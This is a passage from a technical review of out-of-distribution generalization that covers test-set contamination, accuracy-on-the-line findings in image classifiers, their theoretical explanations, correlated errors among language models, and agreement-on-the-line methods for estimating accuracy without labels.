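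Spiesberger and colleagues also searched for semantic duplicates, which are training examples worded differently from a test item but so similar in content that learning to solve the training example is enough to solve the test item. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. When they mixed artificial duplicates of MuSR items into training data at 4 in 10,000, the rate they estimate for real corpora, accuracy on held-out MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points.

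Some of this is legitimate. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which programmers often do, so a model that has practised it has learned something useful. But a high score then mostly reflects performance on familiar exercises, so it is much stronger evidence about ID use than about unfamiliar problems.

### Where the i.i.d. picture fails

Even when people agree on a reference distribution, the training examples are rarely independent draws from it. Suppose 200 newspapers print the same news-agency story and a developer holds out 1% of pages at random. On average, two copies end up in the held-out set and 198 in the training set, so the model may have a low loss on those two because it memorized the story. Removing exact copies does not remove rewritten ones. Splitting by website or date separates the copies better, but the held-out pages then come from different sites or a later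 period, so the test is no longer strictly in-distribution.

Generation also changes the distribution of the model's inputs. In pretraining, the model continues text that somebody else wrote, but when it answers, it continues a prompt followed by its own earlier tokens. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the text somewhere unlike anything in the corpus, only about 13% of 200-token answers (0.99²⁰⁰) avoid this. A low average loss on human text doesn't guarantee that the model continues well from its own mistakes.

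In a forum comment, Randall argued on similar grounds that a new model's prompts and responses are both out of distribution, since its training data contain no prompts written for it and none of its responses. But Randall also noted that the responses, unlike the prompts, are optimized to be in distribution. The argument fits pretraining best, because later training stages use conversations and the model's own responses.

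Reinforcement learning reduces this mismatch, but the training distribution then moves. The aim is to maximize the average reward

E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the prompts and y from the model's responses to x.

The prompts can stay the same, but every update to the weights changes the distribution of y. Suppose a model first solves 20% of problems with algebra and guesses the rest. If algebra earns more reward, its share might rise to 95%. Later updates would then use hardly any guessed solutions, so no single distribution describes the whole run. Agents act over many steps, so their inputs change too. For example, a coding agent that deletes a file gets different error messages from one that edits it. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares ensuring the robustness of such systems to monitoring a dynamical system rather than certifying a fixed classifier.

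The confidence interval on a benchmark is still valid under the same conditions as before, because each test prompt still leads to one response (or one whole attempt by an agent), which gets one score. But the benchmark's distribution need not match anything in training.

### Distance, direction and a declared reference

In the forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd argues that dividing tests into ID and OOD is too coarse, because a test's distance and direction from the training data are crucial. Herd pictures the training set as an island. Suppose a network learns to recognize forks from examples with three or five tines. A four-tined fork is in a lake, surrounded by training data. A six-tined fork is in a bay, familiar in every respect but one, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below is far out to sea. Herd places most evaluations of AI systems near the shore,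 and is concerned about models trained as chatbots that later face much larger decisions.

The experiments by Zhao and colleagues give this some support. They compared familiar combinations of operations, new combinations of familiar operations, combinations with one unfamiliar operation, and entirely unfamiliar ones. The average edit distance between the models' output and the correct text was 0 in the first condition and rose to 0.13, 0.17 and 0.30 in the others. Exact match fell from 100% to 0.01%, 0% and 0%, so this stricter score barely distinguished the last three conditions.

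The number of tines is an obvious dimension for comparing forks, but there is no agreed list of dimensions for comparing prompts. escher 1 asks how surprised we should be if a model completed a task 80% or 50% similar to one it had trained on, and calls these "basically nonsense questions" because nobody has specified the metric. MAUVE does measure how similar two distributions of text are, but it doesn't identify which differences will affect a model's answers.

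One reply is that researchers can measure generalization against a declared reference distribution without knowing what a model trained on. To find out whether scores on SQuAD predict scores on NewsQA, they need many models and two fixed test sets, and the result is useful to anyone choosing a model by its SQuAD score. This seems right for prediction, but a declared reference isn't enough to explain a gap between the scores. The same ten-point drop could come from specialization in one model, harder questions for another, and leaked SQuAD items in the training data of a third.

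### What a study has to state

Researchers who call a test OOD therefore have to name the reference distribution and say which models were trained on it, at which stage and with how many examples. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the term "locus" for the pair of stages between which the data differ, and offers evaluation cards for recording it. Farquhar and Gal's template covers the scope of the shift. Readers also need evidence that the distributions differ, either from how the researchers built the test, as with the typos, or from a measurement such as MAUVE.

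A study should report each model's training cut-off and whether anyone searched the training data for the test items and close equivalents. If the data are secret, it should state that instead. It should also describe the prompt format, the available tools and the scoring rule, because changing any of them can turn a success into a failure on the same question.

Awadalla and colleagues use SQuAD as the reference distribution and test models on 15 other question-answering datasets that have not been artificially altered. The models have different pretraining corpora, and all except the zero-shot ones were adapted using SQuAD training examples. "OOD" therefore means "not SQuAD" for every model, and for the adapted models it also means "unlike the examples used to adapt them".

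## The accuracy-on-the-line finding

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tested thousands of image classifiers and found that a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy could often be predicted closely from its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. When they plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, the models fell close to a single rising line. This finding is called accuracy-on-the-line. Theory does not guarantee it, since the model with the best ID score could still do badly on other data.

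### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found the line while studying overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they tested whether years of reusing the same test images had inflated scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They made a dataset reproduction of each, meaning a new test set built by the original procedure. For CIFAR-10, they took new images from the larger collection that the original came from, and two graduate students on the team labelled them in place of the paid labellers used for the original. For ImageNet, they collected photos uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out those that showed the named object. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images and the new ImageNet set had 10,000.

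Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described each relation well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

By the first formula, a model with 90% accuracy on the old pictures gets about 79% on the new ones, and a model with 95% gets about 88%. A model that scores 5 points higher on the old set thus scores about 8.5 points higher on the new set. This is evidence against overfitting. If later models had improved mainly by fitting the old test images, each extra point on the old set should have come with less than one extra point on the new set. However, Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that affects every model by about the same amount.

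"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" favors the explanation that models scored lower on the new images because those images were slightly harder. The researchers recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object, and chose new images whose frequencies matched those of the old ones. Average accuracy on this set was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. When they instead chose the ten images with the highest frequency in each class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. In both cases, the models' new scores followed a line when plotted against their original scores.

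Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that much of the ImageNet drop was a side effect of the matching. With only about ten workers per image, the measured frequencies were noisy. If you flip many fair coins ten times each, a few will land heads every time, but they will still land heads about half the time when you flip them again. Similarly, many Flickr images seemed to match an ImageNet image because the workers who saw them happened to select them unusually often. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

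Small details in how people build a test set can thus change the size of the accuracy drop, but they had much less effect on how the models ranked.

### Other datasets and robust models

A reproduction is a very small shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) also tested larger ones in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Four of the test sets contained unaltered images that researchers had collected separately from ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on these sets with an R² of 1.00 for the ImageNet reproduction, 0.95 for a set of objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames.

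Taori and colleagues fitted these lines to 78 ordinary models. They also tested 86 models built with techniques meant to improve robustness, such as training on distorted images. On these four test sets, most of those models were on the line too, so their OOD accuracy was about the same as that of an ordinary model with equal ID accuracy. The study introduced the term "effective robustness" for the amount by which a model's OOD accuracy exceeds the line's prediction.

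The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, and their advantage was small. One model trained on an extra 300 million images lost 7.5 points on the ImageNet reproduction, where the line predicted 8.6. Another model trained on the same images was slightly below the line.

### The 2021 experiments

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues tested how widely the pattern holds. For each pair of distributions, D and D′, they followed three steps:

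1. Train many models on samples from D, varying the architecture, the training settings, the random seed and the number of examples.
2. Test every model on held-out examples from D and on examples from D′.
3. Plot one point per model and check how closely the points follow a line.

For "Accuracy on the Line", researchers trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 tests, many of them on snapshots saved during training. The models ranged from large neural networks to simple older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. The table shows some of the results.

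| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second reproduction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the 2019 reproduction | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
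| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects on new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photos (pretrained models) | Photos from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos (models trained from scratch) | Photos from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is especially relevant to practice. Models had to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use, and the OOD score was a model's accuracy in the region where it did worst, usually Africa. The test changed both the period and the mix of regions, but ID accuracy still predicted the OOD score closely.

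The fit was looser for wildlife photos, perhaps partly because of measurement error. Miller and colleagues scored these models by macro F1, which gives every species equal weight, and many species had ten or fewer test photos.

They also varied one factor at a time in three types of model trained on CIFAR-10, including a ResNet, a widely used kind of neural network. They varied the ResNet's depth from 18 to 101 layers and its learning rate, the size of each update to its weights, from 0.00001 to 10. They tested the ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data. They also cut the training set from 50,000 pictures to as few as 1,000. Accuracy changed a great deal, but the points stayed on the line from the main experiment, with an R² of 0.99 in each case.

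These choices changed a model's ID and OOD accuracy together, so the model stayed on the line. A partly trained ResNet had about the same OOD accuracy as a fully trained but weaker model with the same ID accuracy. Similarly, Taori and colleagues had found that training on as little as 1/32 of the ImageNet images lowered accuracy on both the original test set and the reproduction but did not change the relation between the two accuracies.

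### The probit scale

A straight line through ordinary percentages can't be right for all models. By the CIFAR-10 formula above, a model with 40% accuracy on the old pictures would score −5% on the new ones. Miller and colleagues therefore plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 97.7% to 99.9% covers slightly more distance than going from 84% to 97.7%.

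The results of Recht and colleagues show why this helps. In percentage points, better models seem to be more robust, but on the probit scale all seven CIFAR-10 models in their summary table lose about the same amount. The weakest model scored 85.6% on the old pictures and 73.1% on the new ones, a loss of 12.5 points. The best scored 98.4% and 95.5%, a loss of 2.9 points. On the probit scale, the weakest model goes from 1.06 to 0.62 and the best from 2.14 to 1.70, and the loss for all seven is between 0.42 and 0.47.

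Other shifts have lines with other slopes. Suppose the line passes through the origin with a slope of 0.7:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = 0.7 × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

| ID accuracy | On the probit scale | Times 0.7 | Predicted OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 88% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 95% |

When in-distribution accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, out-of-distribution accuracy rises by about 7 points. The model with 99% in-distribution accuracy still makes about five times as many errors out of distribution as in distribution.

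The line therefore differs from the diagonal, where ID and OOD accuracy are equal. In this example, the three models lose about 8, 7 and 4 points of accuracy, but someone who knows the line can predict each loss. The classical bounds can guarantee a precise prediction only when the two accuracies are nearly equal. In the experiments, OOD accuracy was often well below ID accuracy but still easy to predict from it.

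The line does not depend on the choice of scale. For CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-V2, Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 with ordinary percentages and 1.0 on the probit scale. The logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which Taori and colleagues used, works about as well. All three scales rank the models in the same order, because a higher accuracy always gets a higher value.

However, predicting a model's OOD accuracy requires the line for that particular shift, and fitting the line takes several models and labelled OOD data. If the line always rises, ID accuracy alone is still enough to rank the models by OOD accuracy, which explains much of the finding's appeal.

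### Exceptions

Miller and colleagues also reported cases in which the relation was weak or absent. The clearest was detecting tumours in small images of lymph node tissue. The training images came from three hospitals, and the OOD images came from another hospital that stained and scanned its samples differently. The R² was 0.40, and among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

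Random variation between training runs doesn't seem to explain this, because averaging each model over ten runs left the R² at 0.39. The R² rose to 0.77 when Miller and colleagues randomly altered the colours of the training images to imitate the differences between hospitals. Even then, models with similar ID accuracy could differ widely in accuracy at the new hospital.

Random noise was another exception. The R² was 0.44 for CIFAR-10 pictures with independent Gaussian noise, compared with 0.990 for fog. It was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures, which fits the paper's theoretical model.

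A poor ID test set can also hide the correlation between ID and OOD scores. Wildlife cameras take photos in bursts, and an early version of the wildlife dataset split each camera's photos at random, so some ID test photos were almost identical to training photos. Fine-tuned models all had high ID scores on this version, but their OOD scores varied widely. The correlation was much stronger in a later version that split the photos by date. Leaked test items could have a similar effect on language models' benchmark scores.

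Miller and colleagues also fine-tuned models that had been pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, pretraining raised both ID and OOD accuracy, and the models stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On the wildlife photos, pretrained models followed a different line. One possible reason is that ImageNet contains photos from many viewpoints, which may help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

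Models with no training on CIFAR-10 also departed from its line. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers zero-shot on CIFAR-10 and its reproduction by counting, for example, any breed of dog as "dog". These models were above the line but still below the diagonal. This suggests that accuracy usually drops both because models trained on CIFAR-10 specialise in its particular pictures and because the new pictures are harder for current models in general.

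### Choosing the model with the best ID accuracy

People often take these results as a reason to choose the model with the best ID accuracy, expecting it to also do best on other data. Miller and colleagues endorse this rule if the relevant shifts follow the line. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on data from several sources, calls the relation "a useful heuristic for model selection", although the rule failed in its own tests.

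*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) also supports the finding. It compared several measures that might predict a model's OOD error, and ID error was the best predictor available from ID data. Accuracy on other OOD datasets predicted OOD error even better, so it is the better measure to use when such data is available.

The essay on benchmarks from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than accuracy figures do. One example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible, apart from its size. The best-known ImageNet architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. But the researchers trained each architecture from scratch on ImageNot, so the result shows that good architectures remain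 good when retrained, and leaves open whether an already trained model keeps its rank on data unlike its training data.

The rule relies on four premises:

- The models share their training data.
- The shift is of a mild, natural kind.
- The models in the comparison represent the ones that somebody could train.
- The average OOD score is what matters.

A pretrained zero-shot model above the line can score lower ID than a fine-tuned model on the line and still do better OOD, so ID scores can give the wrong OOD ranking when models have different training data. This is a serious problem for language models, because developers train them on different and often secret collections of text. The Max Planck essay compares testing them to giving an exam for which some students have had more practice, and suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them.

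It is hard to tell in advance whether a shift will produce a linear relation. Artificial fog produced a tight line, but the change of hospital, a natural shift, did not. Deliberately selected test images can also distort the relation. Taori and colleagues tested their models on ImageNet-A, which contains only images that one ResNet had misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than that ResNet scored close to chance. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

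Miller and colleagues suggest that if models' in-distribution and OOD accuracies fall on a line for one shift, they probably will for similar shifts too. This assumption is sensible, but nobody has defined how similar the shifts need to be. The only sure way to find out is to test several models on labelled data from the new distribution, and someone who has done that can pick the model with the best OOD score without relying on the line.

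The premise about which models are compared is necessary because the line describes the models people have built, not every possible model. Miller and colleagues conjecture that any model trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, by minimising its average loss on the training set, will be within about one point of the line for the 2019 reproduction. They also explain how to build a model far from the line, by replacing half of the answers of the best CIFAR-10 model from 2019 with random guesses among the ten classes. The resulting model's accuracy is about 54% on the old pictures and 53% on the new ones, whereas the line through the 2019 models predicts about 37% on the new ones. This model would not be useful, but a new training method could produce useful models that are also far from the line.

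Even among ordinary models, the line is more useful for telling strong models from weak ones than for ranking the top models. In the 2019 study, the top ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the old images and the fourth-placed model scored 82.5%. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, but before rounding, the fourth-placed model ranked first and the former leader ranked third.

An average OOD score can also hide poor results for some groups. For the satellite images, the line held for the worst region as well as for the average. *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, however, examined what happens when the mix of labels from each data source changes, and found that accuracy on the model's worst group ID was not a strong predictor of worst-group accuracy OOD across five training runs that differed only in their random seed.

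The evidence for the line comes from image models whose task-specific training data the researchers knew. Some work on language models already assumes a similar relation. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats it as a trivial source of correlation between OOD scores and removes it statistically before comparing the scores. But language models differ more in their training data, and people use them for a much wider range of tasks, so all four premises need testing again.

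## Why a line could appear: Gaussian data and shared errors

Experiments on image classifiers showed that a line often appears, but they give little guidance about when to expect one. Some researchers have tried to explain the line by the distribution of the data, and others by the tendency of models to fail on the same examples. Neither explanation requires the inputs to be images, so both could apply to language models if their assumptions hold there.

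### Deriving a line from Gaussian data

Miller and colleagues derived a line for a simple classification problem. Each example is a list of d numbers, x, with a label y that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Examples labelled 1 follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean μ, and examples labelled −1 follow one with mean −μ. Both distributions have standard deviation σ in every direction.

A linear classifier has one weight for each of the d numbers. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. If θ is the list of weights, this sum is θ·x, and the classifier answers 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its accuracy follows in three steps:

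1. The answer is right whenever y(θ·x) is positive.
2. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so y(θ·x) has a normal distribution. Its mean is θ·μ and its standard deviation is σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ.
3. A normal variable is positive with probability Φ(mean/standard deviation).

Accuracy on the original distribution D is therefore

Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

The probit scale undoes Φ and leaves θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖), which measures how far apart the classifier puts the two classes compared with the noise.

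Now suppose the distribution shifts to D′, with mean αμ + βΔ and standard deviation γσ. The factor α stretches or shrinks the old difference between the classes, and γ does the same to the noise. Δ is a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction. Substituting the new values gives

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on D′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on D) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

Without the last term, every classifier would lie exactly on a line through the origin with slope α/γ. The last term is the classifier's distance from that line, and it depends on the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. Miller and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance from the line is at most

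(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

They simulated this with d = 100,000, σ = 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. The mean μ had length 1, so the random part of the shift was half as long as μ. Even so, the typical distance from the line is only 0.05 on the probit scale. For a classifier with 84% ID accuracy, the line gives an OOD accuracy of 76%, and a deviation of 0.05 changes this by about 1.6 percentage points. With d = 100 and the other settings unchanged, the typical distance would be 1.6, and there would be no visible line.

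The bound grows slowly with the number of classifiers. At δ = 0.05 it is 0.14 for one classifier and 0.23 for 1,000 classifiers at once. In the simulation, nearest neighbours and random forests also followed the line, although the theorem doesn't cover these nonlinear methods.

### Three ways to break the line

The derivation assumes that the shift does not depend on the classifier. If someone chooses Δ after seeing θ, the cosine can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Miller and colleagues pointed a shift of length 0.03 directly against one classifier, which moved that classifier 0.47 below the line. That is about ten times the typical effect of a random shift of length 1. ImageNet-A is a real test set of this kind, made up of images that all fooled one particular ResNet, and models' accuracies on it did not follow a single line.

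Pretraining can break the same assumption in a classifier's favour. If the pretraining data contain information about Δ, θ can point partly towards Δ, which puts the classifier above the line. When Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled D′, OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. Classifiers with the same number of extra examples seemed to follow their own line, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The broken assumption matters most for language models, because they are pretrained on huge collections of text that may resemble almost any test set.

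The third assumption concerns the noise. The theorem requires the same amount of noise in every direction. More generally, an exact line appears if the shift multiplies the covariance (which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together) by a constant. Suppose instead that some of the numbers have a variance of 0.005 and others a variance of 0.5, and the shift adds 0.125 to each, as in one of the simulations. A classifier that uses only the quiet numbers now faces 26 times as much variance. One that uses only the loud numbers faces 1.25 times as much. Probit accuracy is divided by the square root of these factors:

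| Classifier uses | ID accuracy | Probit ID accuracy | Divided by | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet numbers | 97.7% | 2 | 5.1 | 65% |
| Loud numbers | 84.1% | 1 | 1.12 | 81% |

The classifier with the better ID accuracy now does worse OOD, even though the shift only added plain random noise.

Pictures also vary more in some directions than in others. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so broad patches of light and dark vary a lot between pictures and fine detail varies little. Independent noise on each pixel therefore obscures the fine detail first. To test this explanation, Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, which raised the R² from 0.44 to 0.93.

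Changing the one condition the theory identified restored most of the linear relationship, which is good evidence that covariance matters. It doesn't show that the theory describes real images. Artificial fog presumably changes the covariance of images too, yet it gave a tighter line than the matched noise did. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't predict which real shifts will produce a line.

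The theorem also covers only linear classifiers on Gaussian data, while language models are not linear and text is not Gaussian. The last layer of a neural network is often a linear classifier, but applying the theorem to that layer alone gives no reason for two networks to share a slope. Each network's earlier layers compute different inputs to the last layer, so the two networks would not share the same μ and Δ.

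### Models that fail on the same examples

The other explanation needs no assumption about the shape of the data. An early version appears in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), the first report on the new CIFAR-10 test set. Suppose both test sets mix easy and hard pictures, and any model with error rate e on the easy ones has error rate 4e on the hard ones. If 10% of the old pictures are hard, the model's error rate on the old test set is 0.9e + 0.1 × 4e = 1.3e. If 20% of the new pictures are hard, its error rate on the new test set is 0.8e + 0.2 × 4e = 1.6e. Every model's error rate is about 1.23 times as high on the new test set, so the models' accuracies lie on a line.

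With two groups, the line is straight on ordinary axes, but the accuracies of real models fit a line better on the probit scale. In 2019, Recht and colleagues therefore replaced the two groups with a continuous range of difficulty and gave each model a single skill level, which produces a straight line on the probit scale. Miller and colleagues object that nobody knows what "difficulty" corresponds to in real images.

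Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, replaced difficulty with a measurable quantity, the dominance probability. For any two models, this is the probability that the less accurate model gets an example right and the more accurate one gets it wrong. If it is zero for every pair, the models are "ordered", and each model solves every example that weaker models solve.

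Imagine 100 test items in order of difficulty. Model A solves the first 60, model B the first 70 and model C the first 80. A new test set contains the same kinds of item in different proportions:

| Kind of item | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| All three models solve it | 60 | 50 |
| Only B and C solve it | 10 | 11 |
| Only C solves it | 10 | 9 |
| No model solves it | 20 | 30 |

The models' accuracies change from 60%, 70% and 80% to 50%, 61% and 70%. A line through A and C would put B at 60%, so B is 1 point off the line. The large changes, in the first and last rows, lower all three accuracies by the same amount, so they can't move B off the line. Only changes in the two middle rows can, and each of those rows changed by a tenth of its old size. Mania and Sra proved that in this situation B can't be more than 1 point from the line.

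Their result requires two conditions: the models must be nearly ordered, and the shift must not change the frequency of the middle rows too much. Either condition alone is too weak, as their examples show:

- Suppose the models are ordered but the shift is large, so the new test set has 50 items that all three models solve, 40 that only B and C solve and none that only C solves. The accuracies are then 50%, 90% and 90%, and B is 20 points above the line.
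- Suppose the shift is as small as the one between ImageNet and its reproduction, but the three models make their mistakes independently. Their accuracies could then become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. B would be 16.3 points below the line, and below A. Ordered models could deviate by at most 5.5 points under the same shift.

Mania and Sra then checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet models. The dominance probability was below 9% for every pair of models and below 5% for 76% of pairs. It would be 18% for two models with accuracies of 60% and 70% that made their mistakes independently. Mania and Sra also compared how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurred on the old and new pictures for each group of three models. For 95% of the patterns, the new frequency was between 1 and 1.25 times the old one, give or take half a percentage point.

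With those values and a dominance probability of 5%, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can be at most about 2.3 points from a suitable line. With the range of frequencies that covers every pattern, they can be up to 4.2 points away. Among the 66 models, the largest distance from the fitted line was 4.4 points on ordinary axes and 1 point on the probit scale.

The theory accounts for a rough line but not for the very tight one on the probit scale. Mania and Sra suggest that the probit scale may not be special, because two straight segments on ordinary axes fit the ImageNet models almost as well (R² of 0.997 versus 0.998). The theory gives a poor guarantee for CIFAR-10, where some rare patterns became much more common on the new pictures, even though the CIFAR-10 line is one of the tightest.

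This explanation is also partly circular. The second condition requires that the models' shared successes and failures occur about as often on the new data as on the old, which is close to what we wanted to explain. Checking it also requires labelled OOD data. The first condition is easier to check, but Mania and Sra say they don't know why models are so similar. It could be the training data, the architectures or something else.

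In this theory, a new model might leave the line if it solves examples that the older ones fail on, because it is then not ordered with respect to them and the guarantee no longer applies. Mania and Sra guess that this is true of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from many sources. CLIP was the only model they knew of with clearly better accuracy on the ImageNet reproduction than the line predicts.

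### Do language models share their errors?

Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
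| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company matched more often, by about 7 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points on Helm. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for the company and, on Hugging Face, the architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though there is no publicly stated connection between them.

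This suggests that language models are similar in the way Mania and Sra require, but it measures something different. Suppose one model has 60% accuracy and another has 70%. If the weaker model never succeeds where the stronger one fails, both fail on 30% of the questions. If their errors are independent, both fail on 12% of the questions, and only the weaker one succeeds on another 18%. In either case, the models could choose the same wrong answer every time they both fail, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the figures Kim and colleagues report.

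The questions may also cause some of the matching errors. If one wrong option is especially tempting, or the answer key is wrong, good models will tend to choose the same answer and be marked wrong. The study didn't compare the models' errors before and after a distribution shift, so the second condition remains untested for these models.

Kim and colleagues also tried using one strong model's answers as the answer key. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the strong model counted as correct. Agreement between models is therefore a poor direct substitute for accuracy, although changes in agreement from one dataset to another can still be useful.

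### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, right or wrong. They plotted each pair's agreement on OOD data against its agreement on ID data, using the probit scale. The pairs' agreements followed a line when the models' accuracies did, with nearly the same slope and intercept, but not otherwise. They call this pattern agreement-on-the-line.

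| Shift | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to its first reproduction | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to its second reproduction | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet to its reproduction | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photos, other cameras | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
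| Tumour images, other hospital | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Among the first four shifts, only the second reproduction of CIFAR-10 had a statistically significant difference between the slopes.

This is useful because nobody needs labels to check whether two models agree. Someone with labelled ID data, unlabelled OOD data and several models can estimate OOD accuracy as follows:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on the labelled ID data.
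2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the ID data and on the OOD data.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line, OOD agreement = a × ID agreement + b.
4. Check that the line fits well. If it does, estimate each model's OOD accuracy as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84.1% of the ID examples and 72.6% of the OOD examples, and another pair agrees on 93.3% and 84.1%. On the probit scale, these points are (1, 0.6) and (1.5, 1), so the line through them has slope a = 0.8 and intercept b = −0.2. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit accuracy of 1.28, so its estimated OOD probit accuracy is 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.2 = 0.83, or about 80% accuracy. In practice, the fit should use many more pairs.

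This simple version, called ALine-S, can never change the ranking of the models if the slope is positive, because it applies the same rising function to every ID accuracy. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how much each model agrees with the others. For each pair, it sets up the equation

average probit OOD accuracy = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a × (average probit ID accuracy − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement))

With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 such equations and n unknown OOD accuracies, so at least three models are needed. A least-squares fit finds the accuracies that best satisfy the equations. If a model agrees with the others unusually rarely on OOD data, its estimate falls below the line.

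Baek and colleagues tested ALine-D on eight shifts with a strong line. Its average error was between 0.3 and 2.1 points on seven of them and 3.9 points on the second reproduction of CIFAR-10. On the satellite images it was 1.3 points, compared with 9.0 points for a method that uses agreement itself as the estimate of accuracy. Someone with only one model can compare copies of it saved during training, which gave average errors of 2.2 points on the first reproduction of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points on the reproduction of ImageNet.

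Accuracy-on-the-line doesn't guarantee that agreement between models follows the same pattern. If models all lost accuracy on the new data by making the same mistakes, their agreement would stay high. In the experiments by Baek and colleagues, nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement lines had different slopes.

### Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model

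Copies of a pretrained model that differ only in their fine-tuning are more likely to share mistakes than networks trained separately from scratch. They start from the same weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights only a little. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested whether the method still works for such copies. They tried three ways of making the copies differ:

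- starting the last layer from different random weights
- showing the training examples in a different order
- training each copy on a different random tenth of the data

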